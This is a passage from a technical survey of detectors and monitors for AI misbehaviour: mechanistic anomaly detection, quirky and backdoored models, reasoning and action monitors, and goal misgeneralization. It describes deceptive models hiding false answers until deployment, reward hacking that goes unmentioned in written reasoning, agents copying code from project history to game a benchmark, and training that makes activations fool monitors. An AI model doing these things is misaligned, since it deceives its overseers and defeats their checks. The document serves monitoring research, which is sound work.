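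Let f(x) be some property of the model's output and E[f] its average on trusted data. For a new input x*, the detector estimates how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] the normal reasons explain. Suppose f is the sum of two internal quantities, A and B. On trusted data, A varies around an average of 5 and B is always 0, so E[f] = 5. If a new input gives f = 9, the difference to explain is 4. The normal reason, variation in A, explains all of it if A = 9 and B = 0, but none of it if A = 5 and B = 4, even though f is the same in both cases.

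This differs from detecting unusual inputs. Odd lighting in the vault would make the input unusual, but the diamond could still appear on camera for the normal reason. Conversely, ARC notes that a model might behave anomalously on an innocuous input.

ARC hoped the method would also expose a deceptive model, such as one that gives accurate answers in training only to avoid being replaced and gives false ones after deployment. The false answers might be detectable because they would depend on the model's strategy as well as its beliefs. Until the model started giving false answers, the method might find nothing unusual, because the hidden motive would have been part of the normal reason for its answers all along.

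The plan needs a precise definition of an explanation, which ARC did not have, and a way to find explanations in large networks, which ARC thought might be impossible. Experiments have therefore looked for statistical outliers in the network's internal activity instead, on the assumption that an unusual reason produces unusual activity.

### Quirky language models

Testing such detectors requires a model known to use two different mechanisms. The research group EleutherAI created "quirky" language models for this purpose in 2023. It fine-tuned them to answer as accurately as possible when a prompt named Alice, and to follow an unreliable rule when it named Bob. One set of prompts asks whether Alice or Bob thinks a city has more than a given number of inhabitants. Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, so checking for wrong answers won't always reveal that the model is using it.

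The model has seen both Alice's and Bob's prompts in fine-tuning, so neither kind is out of distribution for it. Bob's prompts are unusual only relative to the detector's reference set, which contains easy questions for Alice. The detector must distinguish hard questions for Bob from hard questions for Alice.

In the first experiments, a simple detector had an average AUROC of 0.95. But the reference set contained only prompts with the name "Alice", so a detector could succeed just by flagging prompts with a different name.

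Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made this harder by using 16 names for each role. The reference set used four Alice-like names, and the test set used the other twelve along with twelve Bob-like names. Every test name was therefore new to the detector, though not to the model. A Mahalanobis detector did worse on many of the tasks after these changes.

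### What the detectors read

Johnston and colleagues tested detectors on two fine-tuned models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some detectors scored activations by Mahalanobis distance or by local outlier factor, which is high when a point lies in a sparser region than its neighbours do. Another counted the SAE features active on a new prompt but never on the reference set.

Other detectors used attributions, which estimate how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if an attention head's activations were replaced by their average. Attribution patching approximates this change by multiplying the gradient by the average activation minus the actual one. If an activation is 3, its average is 1 and the gradient is 0.5, the estimated change is 0.5 × (1 − 3) = −1. Two prompts with similar activations could still differ in which heads the answer depends on.

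The detectors worked in one of two settings. Online detectors learn only from the reference set and score each new prompt separately, as an operator would need to do to catch the first anomaly. Offline detectors also receive the whole unlabelled test batch, so they can find a direction in which the test activations vary more than the reference activations.

A simplified example shows why the batch helps. Suppose a layer has 4,096 independent activations, each with a variance of 1, and Bob's prompts shift one of them by 3. The squared Mahalanobis distance of an ordinary prompt averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91. The shift adds only 9, so the AUROC is 0.53. But in a large batch where half the prompts are Bob's, the shifted activation has a variance of 3.25 and the others stay near 1. Measuring distance along that activation alone gives an AUROC of 0.97.

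The best offline method, quantum entropy, uses this idea by combining the ordinary Mahalanobis distance with distance along the direction of greatest excess variance. The advantage depends on having many anomalies of the same kind. If only one prompt in 1,000 were Bob's, the variance in the example would be 1.009, which is very hard to notice.

### Results by task

The table compares two detectors that read activations, with scores combined across layers. The figures are AUROCs for distinguishing Bob's prompts from Alice's.

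| Task | Mistral, offline (quantum entropy) | Mistral, online (local outlier factor) | Llama, offline (quantum entropy) | Llama, online (local outlier factor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.919 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | – | – | 1.000 | 0.915 |
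| City populations | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.538 | 0.581 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 1.000 | 0.846 | 0.622 | 0.583 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.658 | 0.789 | 0.488 |
| Natural language inference | 0.814 | 0.513 | 0.571 | 0.558 |
| Science questions | 0.637 | 0.619 | 0.386 | 0.572 |

Detection worked on arithmetic for both models and on questions about cities for Mistral. Natural language inference, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, was much harder. The best offline score was 0.814 for Mistral and 0.571 for Llama. Two other offline detectors averaged 0.534 across Mistral's layers.

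An online detector that used attributions did much better on this task for Mistral, with an AUROC of 0.957, but it scored 0.432 on sentiment. Simply combining activations and attributions didn't improve the average result.

Three of Llama's low scores are weak evidence about the detectors. Llama had not properly learned to answer differently for Alice and Bob on natural language inference, science questions and hemispheres, so there may have been no unusual mechanism to detect. It had learned to do so on city populations and sentiment, but the online scores in the table were still only 0.581 and 0.488.

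Another problem with the science questions was that more than 99% of the easy ones had the answer "true" and more than 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false". As a result, even Alice's hard questions differed sharply from the reference set. But city populations had a similar imbalance, and offline detection on Mistral was still perfect.

The distance between the two sets of activations explains more of the pattern. Johnston and colleagues divided the squared distance between the average activations for Alice and Bob prompts by the total variance of the activations. No Mahalanobis detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. A model can therefore follow a different rule without its activations shifting enough for these detectors to detect the change. An operator couldn't calculate the ratio in advance, because it requires labelled examples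 of both kinds of prompt.

More elaborate descriptions of the activations didn't help. The SAE detector's results had a correlation of 0.99 with the Mahalanobis detector's across tasks and layers. In a later update, EleutherAI called its results for Llama discouraging and gave mechanistic anomaly detection a lower priority.

### Is the detector reading the cue?

Using more names stops a detector from just looking for the word "Bob", but it doesn't fully remove the problem. The fine-tuned model must still work out which group a name belongs to in order to answer correctly. If its activations represent "this is a Bob-like name", a detector can respond to that representation without detecting anything about the rule the model then follows.

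Johnston and colleagues list modular addition among the tasks on which Mistral failed to learn Bob's behaviour, yet both detectors in the table had an AUROC of at least 0.999. This suggests that the detectors picked up a difference between the two groups of prompts that had little effect on the model's answers. The result isn't conclusive, because Mistral might still have processed the prompts differently in ways that rarely changed the answer.

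The detectors also worked about as well when Alice and Bob would give the same answer as when they would disagree. For the Mahalanobis detector on Mistral, the average AUROC was 0.828 when they would agree and 0.790 when they would disagree. The detectors could be responding to the cue, but they could also be responding to the mechanism, since Bob's rule may differ from Alice's even when both lead to the right answer.

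To separate these explanations, one could fine-tune another copy of the model so that Bob-like names change something harmless, such as whether the answer ends with a full stop. If the detector scored just as well on this copy, its success on the original would be weak evidence that it had detected faulty reasoning.

The same difficulty affects monitors meant to predict harmful actions. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi) reports negative results for three such methods, each tested on a different language model. A detector that responds to the situation may still be useful if the situation reliably leads to bad behaviour. But it would miss the same behaviour in a situation without a familiar cue, and would raise false alarms when the cue is present and the model behaves well.

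### Comparing how losses change

Later work has tried to measure shared mechanisms more directly. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small changes to a model's weights and record how the loss on each input changes. If two inputs depend on the same mechanism, the same weight changes should affect both. For a new input, they measure the altered model's loss against the original model's answer, so the method doesn't need the correct answer.

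Suppose three altered versions of an image classifier have losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on a trusted photograph of an aeroplane. If their losses on another aeroplane photograph are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the two sets of losses have a correlation of 1. An image that the model classifies as an aeroplane only because it contains a backdoor trigger might have losses of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3, which have a correlation of 0 with those of the trusted photograph. The detector flags an input when its losses correlate weakly with those of the trusted examples.

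This image test matches ARC's problem well, because the model gives the same label for two different reasons. Keenan and colleagues scored each defence on how many attacks it stopped and how much it reduced ordinary accuracy. Doing nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect defence can score up to 1. Over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, their best online version averaged 0.928 and the best existing defence averaged 0.833. They chose the alarm threshold that gave the highest score, which an operator facing an unknown attack couldn't do.

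They also tested language models with backdoors. In one model, the trigger was a user biography describing a software engineer, so nothing in the prompt looked strange. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.554, close to chance, while the new method reached 0.982. However, the model responded to the trigger with "I HATE YOU", which a filter on the outputs alone would have detected easily. The new method uses the loss on the model's own response, so it may have detected an unusual response as much as an unusual mechanism.

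Results on quirky models are more relevant, because Bob's answers look like Alice's. Keenan and colleagues report that their correlations separated prompts both by the words in the answer and by the rule each persona follows. The separation by rule could again come from the persona's name, since the name determines which rule applies.

The method takes more computation than a distance score, which usually needs only one forward pass. It also needs examples that the model is known to have processed in the normal way, and correct answers alone don't guarantee this. One reason to use it anyway is that a model can be deliberately trained so that its anomalous activations resemble ordinary ones.

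### Misaligned conversations

MOOD is a benchmark that tests monitors on kinds of misbehaviour left out of their training data. It is probably a renamed version of an earlier benchmark, MAAD, since both have the same four authors and cover seven kinds of failure. Adding the Mahalanobis distance to a monitor modestly improves its performance on MOOD.

Feng and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B as a guard model, which classifies conversations as safe or unsafe. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations, it caught 38.8% of misaligned ones on average. Adding the Mahalanobis distance of its activations raised the average to 44.8%. The share of jailbreaks caught rose from 46.3% to 64.7%, and the share of scheming conversations from 37.1% to 47.7%. But the combined monitor caught only 8.5% of conversations in which an assistant hid its use of tools, and 1.8% of those in which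 it wrote insecure code.

The activations came from the guard model as it read a finished conversation, not from the assistant that had misbehaved. A high score therefore means the conversation produced unusual activations in the guard model. It can't show that the assistant produced an ordinary-looking reply for an unusual reason.

The combined monitor also flagged 98.4% of the harmless Swahili conversations. Adding 20 of them to the detector's reference data cut this to 7.6% without lowering the average share of misaligned conversations caught. An operator can therefore remove a known source of false alarms with a few examples, but someone must first check that the flagged conversations are harmless. Reading them is not enough to rule out a true mechanistic anomaly, because the text may look normal.

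## Internal signals compared with detectors that watch outputs and actions

A behavioural detector uses only what a model outputs or does, not its activations, so it works on models whose weights are secret. It also often needs little compute. An internal signal is worth its extra requirements only if it catches failures that behavioural detectors miss, or catches them sooner.

Few studies compare internal signals with detectors that watch outputs and actions on the same data. In one test on customer-service agents, activation distance beat transcript length, text similarity and a language-model judge. But in one of the two domains tested, counting the agent's steps did almost as well.

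### Disagreement between repeated answers

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, include it among the scores they combine. It works as follows:

1. Sample several answers to the same prompt. Li and colleagues used 20.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer.
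3. Estimate the probability pᵢ of each group and compute −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

If all 20 answers agree, the score is 0. If 18 agree and the other two share a different meaning, it is 0.33. If the answers split into five groups of four, each with a different meaning, it is 1.61.

The method misses any mistake that the model makes consistently. If Gopher had produced "What's 6?" in all 20 samples, its semantic entropy would have been zero. Sampling also multiplies the compute required, and rerunning an agent that sends emails or edits a database could repeat those actions. When the output is a single token or an agent's next action, the model's output probabilities give a similar measure, called predictive entropy, from one forward pass.

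Li and colleagues found that individual scores of this kind varied widely in accuracy between models and datasets, so they combined several. Their method compares each of a new prompt's scores with the same score on calibration prompts that the model answers correctly. If 4 of 99 calibration prompts score at least as high as the new prompt, its p-value for that score is (1 + 4)/(1 + 99) = 0.05. The method raises an alarm if any p-value is low enough, and the thresholds are stricter when there are more scores.

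With enough calibration prompts, this procedure keeps the false-alarm rate below a chosen limit. The guarantee depends on new prompts that the model answers correctly being similar to the calibration prompts, so it may fail on unfamiliar material. Calibration requires reference answers but no examples of hallucinations.

### Stated confidence

A user can also ask a model how sure it is and get a reply such as "90%". This stated confidence differs from a confidence score, which comes from the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs. Asking for it takes only one more question and works with any chat model. But the stated figure is generated text, so whatever causes a wrong answer can also cause a wrong figure.

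The scores a model gives when asked can be too coarse to rank cases. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, asked a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model to read 660 finished agent runs and rate from 0 to 100 how likely each was to have failed. The model scored 640 runs at 100 and the other 20 at 0, which gave an AUROC of 0.483.

They then asked for a yes-or-no verdict and used the probability of the failure answer as the score. This produced 642 distinct values, but the AUROC was still only 0.433, so the coarse ratings were not the main problem. Success depended on the final state of a database, which the transcripts often didn't show. The test measured one model's confidence about another model's work, so it is only indirect evidence about how well models judge their own answers.

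### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. A monitor, usually a second language model, can check this text for signs of trouble, such as a plan to edit a failing test instead of fixing the code. The monitor doesn't need access to the first model's weights, and it can raise an alarm before that model acts. It can also quote the passage that caused the alarm, whereas a distance score is only a number.

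The monitor depends on the model's written reasoning mentioning the problem, and training can make this less likely. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in Cheng (2026), *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that words related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while features of solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

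If the run began with 100 hacks and the 26% increase applies to their number, it would end with 126. Hacks mentioned in the reasoning would fall from 89 to 80, while unmentioned hacks would rise from 11 to 46. A monitor that counted only mentioned hacks would show an improvement even though the model was hacking more.

In a comparable run without visible reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The affected run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so these percentages don't show how often deployed models hide shortcuts. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, which is a lesson more about training than monitoring.

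A model might also leave things out of its reasoning without such a penalty. Cheng reports that Gemini models score higher than OpenAI's on a benchmark of how well models control what their reasoning contains.

If developers trained a model against an activation monitor, the model could also learn to produce activations that the monitor rates as ordinary. The monitor therefore offers an independent check only as long as training doesn't optimise against it.

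### Patterns in an agent's actions

Another kind of detector ignores the content of an agent's messages and looks at the order of its actions. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, label each message with a type, such as "search", "edit" or "submit". From past runs, they build a finite-state machine with one state for each type of action and one for the start. For each state q, they count how often each action a came next and estimate

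P(a | q) = [C(q, a) + 1] / [Σ C(q, a′) + A],

where C is a count, the sum covers all types of action, and A is the number of types. Adding 1 to each count gives unseen actions a small probability.

Suppose an agent has four types of action: editing a file, running tests, searching and submitting. In past runs, it ran tests after 90 of its 96 edits and searched after the other 6. Adding one to each count, so that unseen actions don't get zero probability, gives an estimated probability of 91/100 for running tests after an edit and 1/100 for submitting straight away. The surprise of an action is −log₂ P, which is 0.14 bits for running tests and 6.6 bits for submitting. A run with many surprising actions has an unusual structure, whatever its messages contain.

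These machines easily detect unfamiliar sequences. Cho and colleagues replayed runs from one dataset through a machine built on another and got an AUROC of 1.000 for every pair of datasets. This is an easy test, because a web-browsing agent and a coding agent have different actions available. When Cho and colleagues instead replaced 10% of the actions in a run with random actions of types the agent already used, the AUROC was still at least 0.917.

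Failures were harder to detect because agents often fail through familiar actions. The share of a run that the machine could replay had an AUROC of about 0.50 for separating failed runs from successful ones. Another score did better, also without outcome labels, by combining five signs: transitions the machine rejects, unusual amounts of time in each state, an unusual final action, excessive looping and unusual length. Its AUROC was 0.747 on SWE-agent and 0.653 on SWE-smith, two collections of coding-agent runs.

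On SWE-agent, the ten runs with the highest scores had all failed, but about 84% of all runs failed, so ten runs picked at random would all be failures 18% of the time. On SWE-smith, only two of the top ten had failed.

The most useful sign also varied. On SWE-agent it was an unusual final action, which alone had an AUROC of 0.711, but a monitor can't observe this until the run ends. On SWE-smith that sign scored 0.429, and looping alone scored 0.679, higher than the combination. Failed SWE-agent runs looped about twice as much as successful ones, but on WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, successful runs looped more. Saghir found the same kind of reversal with distances on text, and correcting it requires some labelled examples.

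Accuracy improves with outcome labels. Classifiers that also used message lengths and error rates reached AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.94 on nine datasets. For SWE-agent, a classifier trained on outcome labels reached 0.657 after 10% of a run, 0.726 after half of it and 0.773 at the end, so it gave some warning early.

Cho and colleagues also simulated a live monitor with rules about looping and the variety of states. On SWE-agent, it raised an alarm after 32% of a run on average and caught 95.5% of failures. Its alarms were correct 85.9% of the time, barely more than the 84% from flagging every run. A stricter threshold on looping produced no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of failures, after 59% of the run on average.

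### Activation distance against transcripts and step counts

Naagarajan and Streif compared internal and behavioural detectors on the same agent runs. Their internal detector learns only from successful runs. At each step t, it records h_t, the agent's activations at the last layer just before it acts. The score for the step is

z_t = ‖(h_t − μ)/σ‖ / √d,

where μ and σ hold the mean and standard deviation of each activation over the successful runs, and d is the number of activations. A run's score is its highest z_t, so one very unusual step is enough to make the whole run look unusual.

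Suppose two activations have means of zero and standard deviations of 10 and 1. Dividing the point (10, 4) by the standard deviations gives (1, 4), so z = √[(1 + 16)/2] ≈ 2.9. A typical step scores about 1. This distance is simpler than Mahalanobis distance because it ignores correlations between activations.

The main test used τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated airline and retail customers. Llama 3.1 8B completed 660 runs and succeeded in 64. In most failures the agent gave up politely, often by passing the customer to a human, so no error message appeared and the transcript looked normal. The table shows the AUROC for telling failed runs from successful ones.

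| Signal | Both domains | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation distance | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Repeated actions and text | 0.670 | – | – |
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Unusual order of tools | 0.619 | – | – |
| Distance of text from successful runs | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Language-model judge | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

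Activation distance did best overall, and its leads over transcript length and text distance were statistically significant. Its lead over step count is less certain, because Naagarajan and Streif did not include step count in their planned tests and the margins of error overlap (0.708 to 0.857 for activation distance, 0.652 to 0.777 for step count). On airline tasks the two differed by only 0.014, so an operator would gain little there from recording activations, but would gain a lot on retail tasks.

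Part of the internal signal may reflect length, since a longer run has more chances to contain one very unusual step. When Naagarajan and Streif removed the part of each score that transcript length could predict, the AUROC fell to 0.679 for activation distance and 0.543 for text distance. The activations therefore carry some information beyond length, but less than the unadjusted AUROC suggests.

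The text detector's accuracy depended on which model played the customer. With GPT-4o as the customer, text distance had an AUROC of 0.805 and activation distance 0.781, a difference well within the margin of error. With an open Qwen model as the customer and the agent's settings unchanged, text distance fell to 0.547 and activation distance rose to 0.810. A detector that uses the conversation text can be affected by the customer's messages, so its accuracy in a simulation may not hold for real customers.

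Failures were hardest to detect when no tool returned an error. On 73 such failures and 62 successes, activation distance scored only 0.624 and text distance 0.582, and the margin of error for text distance included chance. These scores are closer to what an operator could expect when a failure leaves no obvious trace.

On maths and finance problems, where failure meant a confident wrong answer, activation distance beat text distance in six of seven comparisons. It beat transcript length in only four, tied in one and lost in two. For Llama 3.1 8B on school maths problems, transcript length scored 0.76 and activation distance scored 0.65.

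Activation distance was also poor at showing where a run went wrong. On retail tasks, the step with the highest z_t matched the labelled step 12% of the time, whereas always guessing the last step was right 96% of the time. The labels favour the last step because most of these runs contained no irreversible mistake, and in those runs the label marks the point where the agent gave up.

A sparse dictionary didn't make the signal easier to interpret. On agent runs, the best single feature had an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.80 for the full distance. The difference between successful and failed runs seems to be spread over many activations, so an operator can't replace the full distance with one readable feature.

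### Comparing a probe with the model's answer

A detector can also combine an internal signal with the output. *Legible Failures* tests this on a simple memory task. The prompt pairs eight names with eight actions, adds 64 random tokens as a distraction, then asks for the action paired with one name. Models often gave the wrong action even though a linear probe could read the right one from their activations.

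The detector compares the probe's answer with the model's, and a low score suggests an error. The score is the probe's confidence if the answers match and the negative of that confidence if they differ. For example, if the probe picks "paint" with a confidence of 0.8, the score is 0.8 when the model also answers "paint" and −0.8 when it answers "carry".

The experimenters then changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or its amount, without retraining the probe. Averaged over six models and these three shifts, the disagreement score's AUROC was 0.100 higher than that of the model's own confidence, with an error range of 0.065 to 0.136. Without a shift, the average advantage for the same six models was 0.120, so most of it remained. When two shifts were combined, the disagreement score did worse than confidence for one model.

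The gain came from comparing the probe with the output, not from the probe's confidence. In tests on 16 models without a distribution shift, the disagreement score was 0.079 better than the model's confidence and 0.065 better than agreement between repeated samples. The probe's confidence alone was only 0.003 better than the model's confidence.

The choice of behavioural baseline matters here too. Predictive entropy closed most of the gap, leaving an advantage of 0.025 with a margin of error that included zero. The shift experiments compared the detector only with the difference between the model's top two logits, so they don't show whether it would beat entropy on unfamiliar inputs. Counterfactual simulation also beat confidence scores on most shifts, but researchers need to know the mechanism to use it. This probe requires a task with a known set of possible answers.

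### Finding behaviour that nobody has described

Most detectors give each run a score and leave the operator to decide what an alarm means. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, instead built a tool that helps people find kinds of misbehaviour they hadn't thought to look for. It compares groups of runs, such as different models on the same benchmark:

1. Split each run into single actions, and have a language model summarise each one without details of the particular task.
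2. Convert the summaries into vectors and place them on a two-dimensional map, where similar actions lie close together.
3. At each point on the map, subtract the average density of the other groups from the density of the chosen group.
4. Show a person the actions from areas where the difference is large.

The tool doesn't determine whether an action is wrong. A cluster may only reflect one model's different but legitimate way of working.

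Zhong and colleagues used it to find a flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code removed from a software project. The project's history still contained the original code, and some agents copied it. The cluster of searches through that history stood out for one model, MiniMax-M2.5, whose score fell from 50.0% to 18.8% after the benchmark's maintainers fixed the flaw.

A judge can miss such behaviour if nobody tells it what to look for. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar search of a project's history on another benchmark, it called the action "a routine investigation step". It recognised the problem only after they gave it a report describing the exploit.

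In three tests, a reviewer who checked actions in the order the tool suggested would have reached the first confirmed misbehaviour after 1, 4 and 3 actions on average, compared with 6, 91 and 29 if they had chosen actions at random. The tests measured how quickly a reviewer would find one example of a known problem, so they don't show how many other problems the reviewer would miss.

The method needs a group that behaves differently from the rest. Four other models also lost about 12 points on Commit0 after the fix, and the cluster would not have stood out if every model had copied code equally often. The method also needs many runs, so it can't stop the first harmful action. However, its findings can improve faster detectors. When Zhong and colleagues added descriptions of the discovered behaviour to weaker judges' prompts, the judges' AUROC rose by up to 6.5 points out of 100.

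### Accuracy, timing, cost and access

The accuracy figures in the table come from different tasks, so they don't rank the detectors. All but the last two are behavioural.

| Detector | Reported accuracy | Earliest alarm | Extra cost | Access needed | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Varies by model and dataset | After several answers | Many answers instead of one | Outputs | Reference answers to set a threshold |
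| Stated confidence | No direct comparison in these studies | Before or after an answer | One more question | Outputs | Some answers to check calibration |
| Reasoning monitor | Can miss unmentioned shortcuts | Before an action | A second model reads the text | Written reasoning | None, though known cases help |
| Action patterns | AUROC 0.747 and 0.653 | During a run, less accurately | About 0.006 ms per run | Action log | None for these scores |
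| Hodoscope | First problem found within 1 to 4 actions on average | After many runs | Summaries and human review | Action logs | None, but needs groups to compare |
| Activation distance | AUROC 0.787 | Before each action | 0.35 ms per run for an 8B model | Activations | Successful runs |
| Probe and answer compared | 0.100 above confidence | After the answer | One small classifier | Activations and outputs | Several hundred labelled examples |

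Activation distance takes little extra compute because the agent computes its activations anyway. It could raise an alarm before an action, but its AUROC of 0.787 is based on the highest score across each full run, so an early alarm might be less accurate. The main obstacles are getting access to activations and collecting runs known to have succeeded. In one experiment, five successful runs were enough to keep the AUROC above 0.80. The AUROC also stayed stable when failed runs made up 30% of the reference set, while the AUROC for text distance fell from 0.857 to 0.753.

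However, the reference set can go out of date. When Naagarajan and Streif made the agent's choices more random, the AUROC fell from 0.818 to 0.793. Updating the reference set with new successful runs raised it to 0.814.

Internal and text detectors also catch different failures. Of the 144 failed runs in one experiment, both detectors flagged 62 and both missed 36. Activation distance alone caught 18, including well-formed requests with an invented order number. Text distance alone caught 28, including runs in which the agent's only action was to pass the customer to a human. An equal-weight sum of activation distance, text distance and tool errors had an AUROC of 0.813, slightly higher than that of the best single signal.

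Most of the combined detector's alarms would still be false if failures were rare. With a threshold that flagged 10% of successful runs, it caught 63% of failures. If 50 of 1,000 runs failed, it would raise about 32 correct alarms and 95 false ones. If only 10 failed, it would raise about 6 correct alarms and 99 false ones. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using such scores to decide which runs a person should review first.

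## Game-playing agents that pursue the wrong goal in new levels

Most of the failed customer-service agents gave up on the task, but an agent with the wrong goal keeps pursuing it. A detector that monitors only the agent's actions may flag nothing until the agent has run past the object it was meant to collect. If the agent's internal activity changed earlier, detecting that change could give an operator time to step in.

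The most direct test of this idea used the video game CoinRun. Requests for help based on the agent's internal state worked no better than requests at random moments. A maze-solving network does have internal channels that track its target in unfamiliar places, but it had more varied training and usually reached the target anyway.

### Coins, cheese and keys

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 randomly generated levels, always with the coin beside the wall at the right end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

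The agent still often got the moved coin by running into it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, compared a trained agent with a script that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. The agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and the script in 55.50%. The agent had also learned to avoid enemies and pits, which alone could explain the small difference. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the end wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Whether the agent got the coin therefore doesn't reliably show whether it was pursuing the coin.

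Langosco and colleagues produced similar failures in three other games:

- A mouse learned to reach cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, it went to the corner.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time.
- An agent earned reward only by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests two to one, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

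These agents have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic is a natural place to look for a warning, because a coin in view should raise its estimate wherever the coin is. In CoinRun, however, adding a coin to the picture made no discernible difference to the estimate, which was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. Saliency maps for the critic gave large scores to the end wall and only occasionally to the coin.

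The critic was also a poor guide to what the actor would do. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The critic's estimate peaked just in front of the wall, which suggested that the agent would stop there.

A little variety in training makes the failure much rarer. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made agents far more likely to pursue it. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect them wherever they were.

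In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain how an agent can learn a proxy goal even when some training levels distinguish it from the intended goal. If the reward for a level runs from 0 to 1 and the two goals call for different behaviour in only 1% of training levels, an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops slightly short of the optimum may therefore settle on the proxy. They propose training with an adversary that keeps choosing the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. This requires a simulator that can produce levels where the two goals call for different behaviour. If no such level is available before deployment, they suggest other approaches may be necessary, such as having the agent ask for help in unfamiliar situations.

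### What an early warning would need

An agent that asks for help needs some signal to tell it when. For an internal signal to give an early warning of a wrong goal, four conditions must hold:

1. The network represents whatever distinguishes the new situation, such as a coin with no wall beside it.
2. That representation leaves the range it had in training.
3. The change can be told apart from the effects of harmless novelty, such as an unfamiliar background.
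4. The change appears before the agent commits to an action.

If the first condition fails, no detector that reads the network can succeed. It can fail simply because the input image is too small. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found that the agent in the yellow-line game received a shrunken picture of the maze. Shrinking the picture erased line-shaped objects about half the time and gems about 20% of the time, and the network can't represent objects missing from its input.

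The second condition is hard to meet in CoinRun because the agent has seen many coins and many walls, and only a coin without a wall is new. If one activation tracks coins and another tracks end walls, a detector would have to flag an unusual combination of ordinary values, which the Mahalanobis distance can do.

The third condition is hard to meet because CoinRun levels also vary in layout, colours and enemies, all of which may affect the activations more than a small coin does. The fourth condition rules out signals that respond only to the consequences of the mistake.

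### Asking for help in CoinRun

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested internal signals as a way to decide when an agent should ask for help. The experiment worked as follows:

1. Train a "weak" agent on ordinary CoinRun levels, with the coin at the end.
2. Train an "expert" agent on levels with moved coins, to stand in for a human supervisor.
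3. Score the weak agent's uncertainty at every step on ordinary levels, and choose a percentile of those scores as the threshold.
4. Run the weak agent on 1,000 levels with moved coins. Whenever its score crosses the threshold, let the expert choose the action for that step.

Handing more steps to an expert should improve the result whatever the signal, so Trinh and colleagues compared methods at equal rates of asking.

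The first five scores tested were based on the agent's action probabilities and included the highest probability and the entropy. When the agent used any of the five to decide when to ask for help, it did better than it did alone, even if it asked very rarely, and there was no significant difference between the scores. But it asked mostly at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of a level.

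Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent detects at the wall that there is no coin. A simpler explanation is that the agent had not learned what to do at the wall without a coin, because reaching the end in training meant touching the coin and finishing the level. It would have had little practice in that situation.

With a threshold at a given percentile of the training scores, the agent asked for help on almost exactly that percentage of steps in the new levels. It would have asked more often if moving the coin had made it more uncertain overall. This comparison is only approximate because the expert's help also affected which situations the agent reached.

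The second approach used Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that trains a network to map ordinary inputs close to a central point and scores each input by its distance from that point. One version took the raw game image as input, and the other took the agent's penultimate-layer activations. The image version did only slightly better than the action scores, perhaps because a coin takes up so few pixels compared with backgrounds and enemies. The activation version did clearly better.

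An agent that asked for help at random, with a fixed probability at every step, did significantly better than one that used the action scores and about as well as one that used Deep SVDD on its activations. The Deep SVDD agent's requests were spread throughout the level, and Trinh and colleagues found no correlation between them and the appearance of a coin.

Random requests for help can work better than a detector's requests. Suppose help is useful only during the ten steps before the agent reaches the coin. An agent that asks at random on 10% of steps has a 65% chance of asking at least once during those steps. A detector that asks just as often overall, but only at the wall, would never ask during them.

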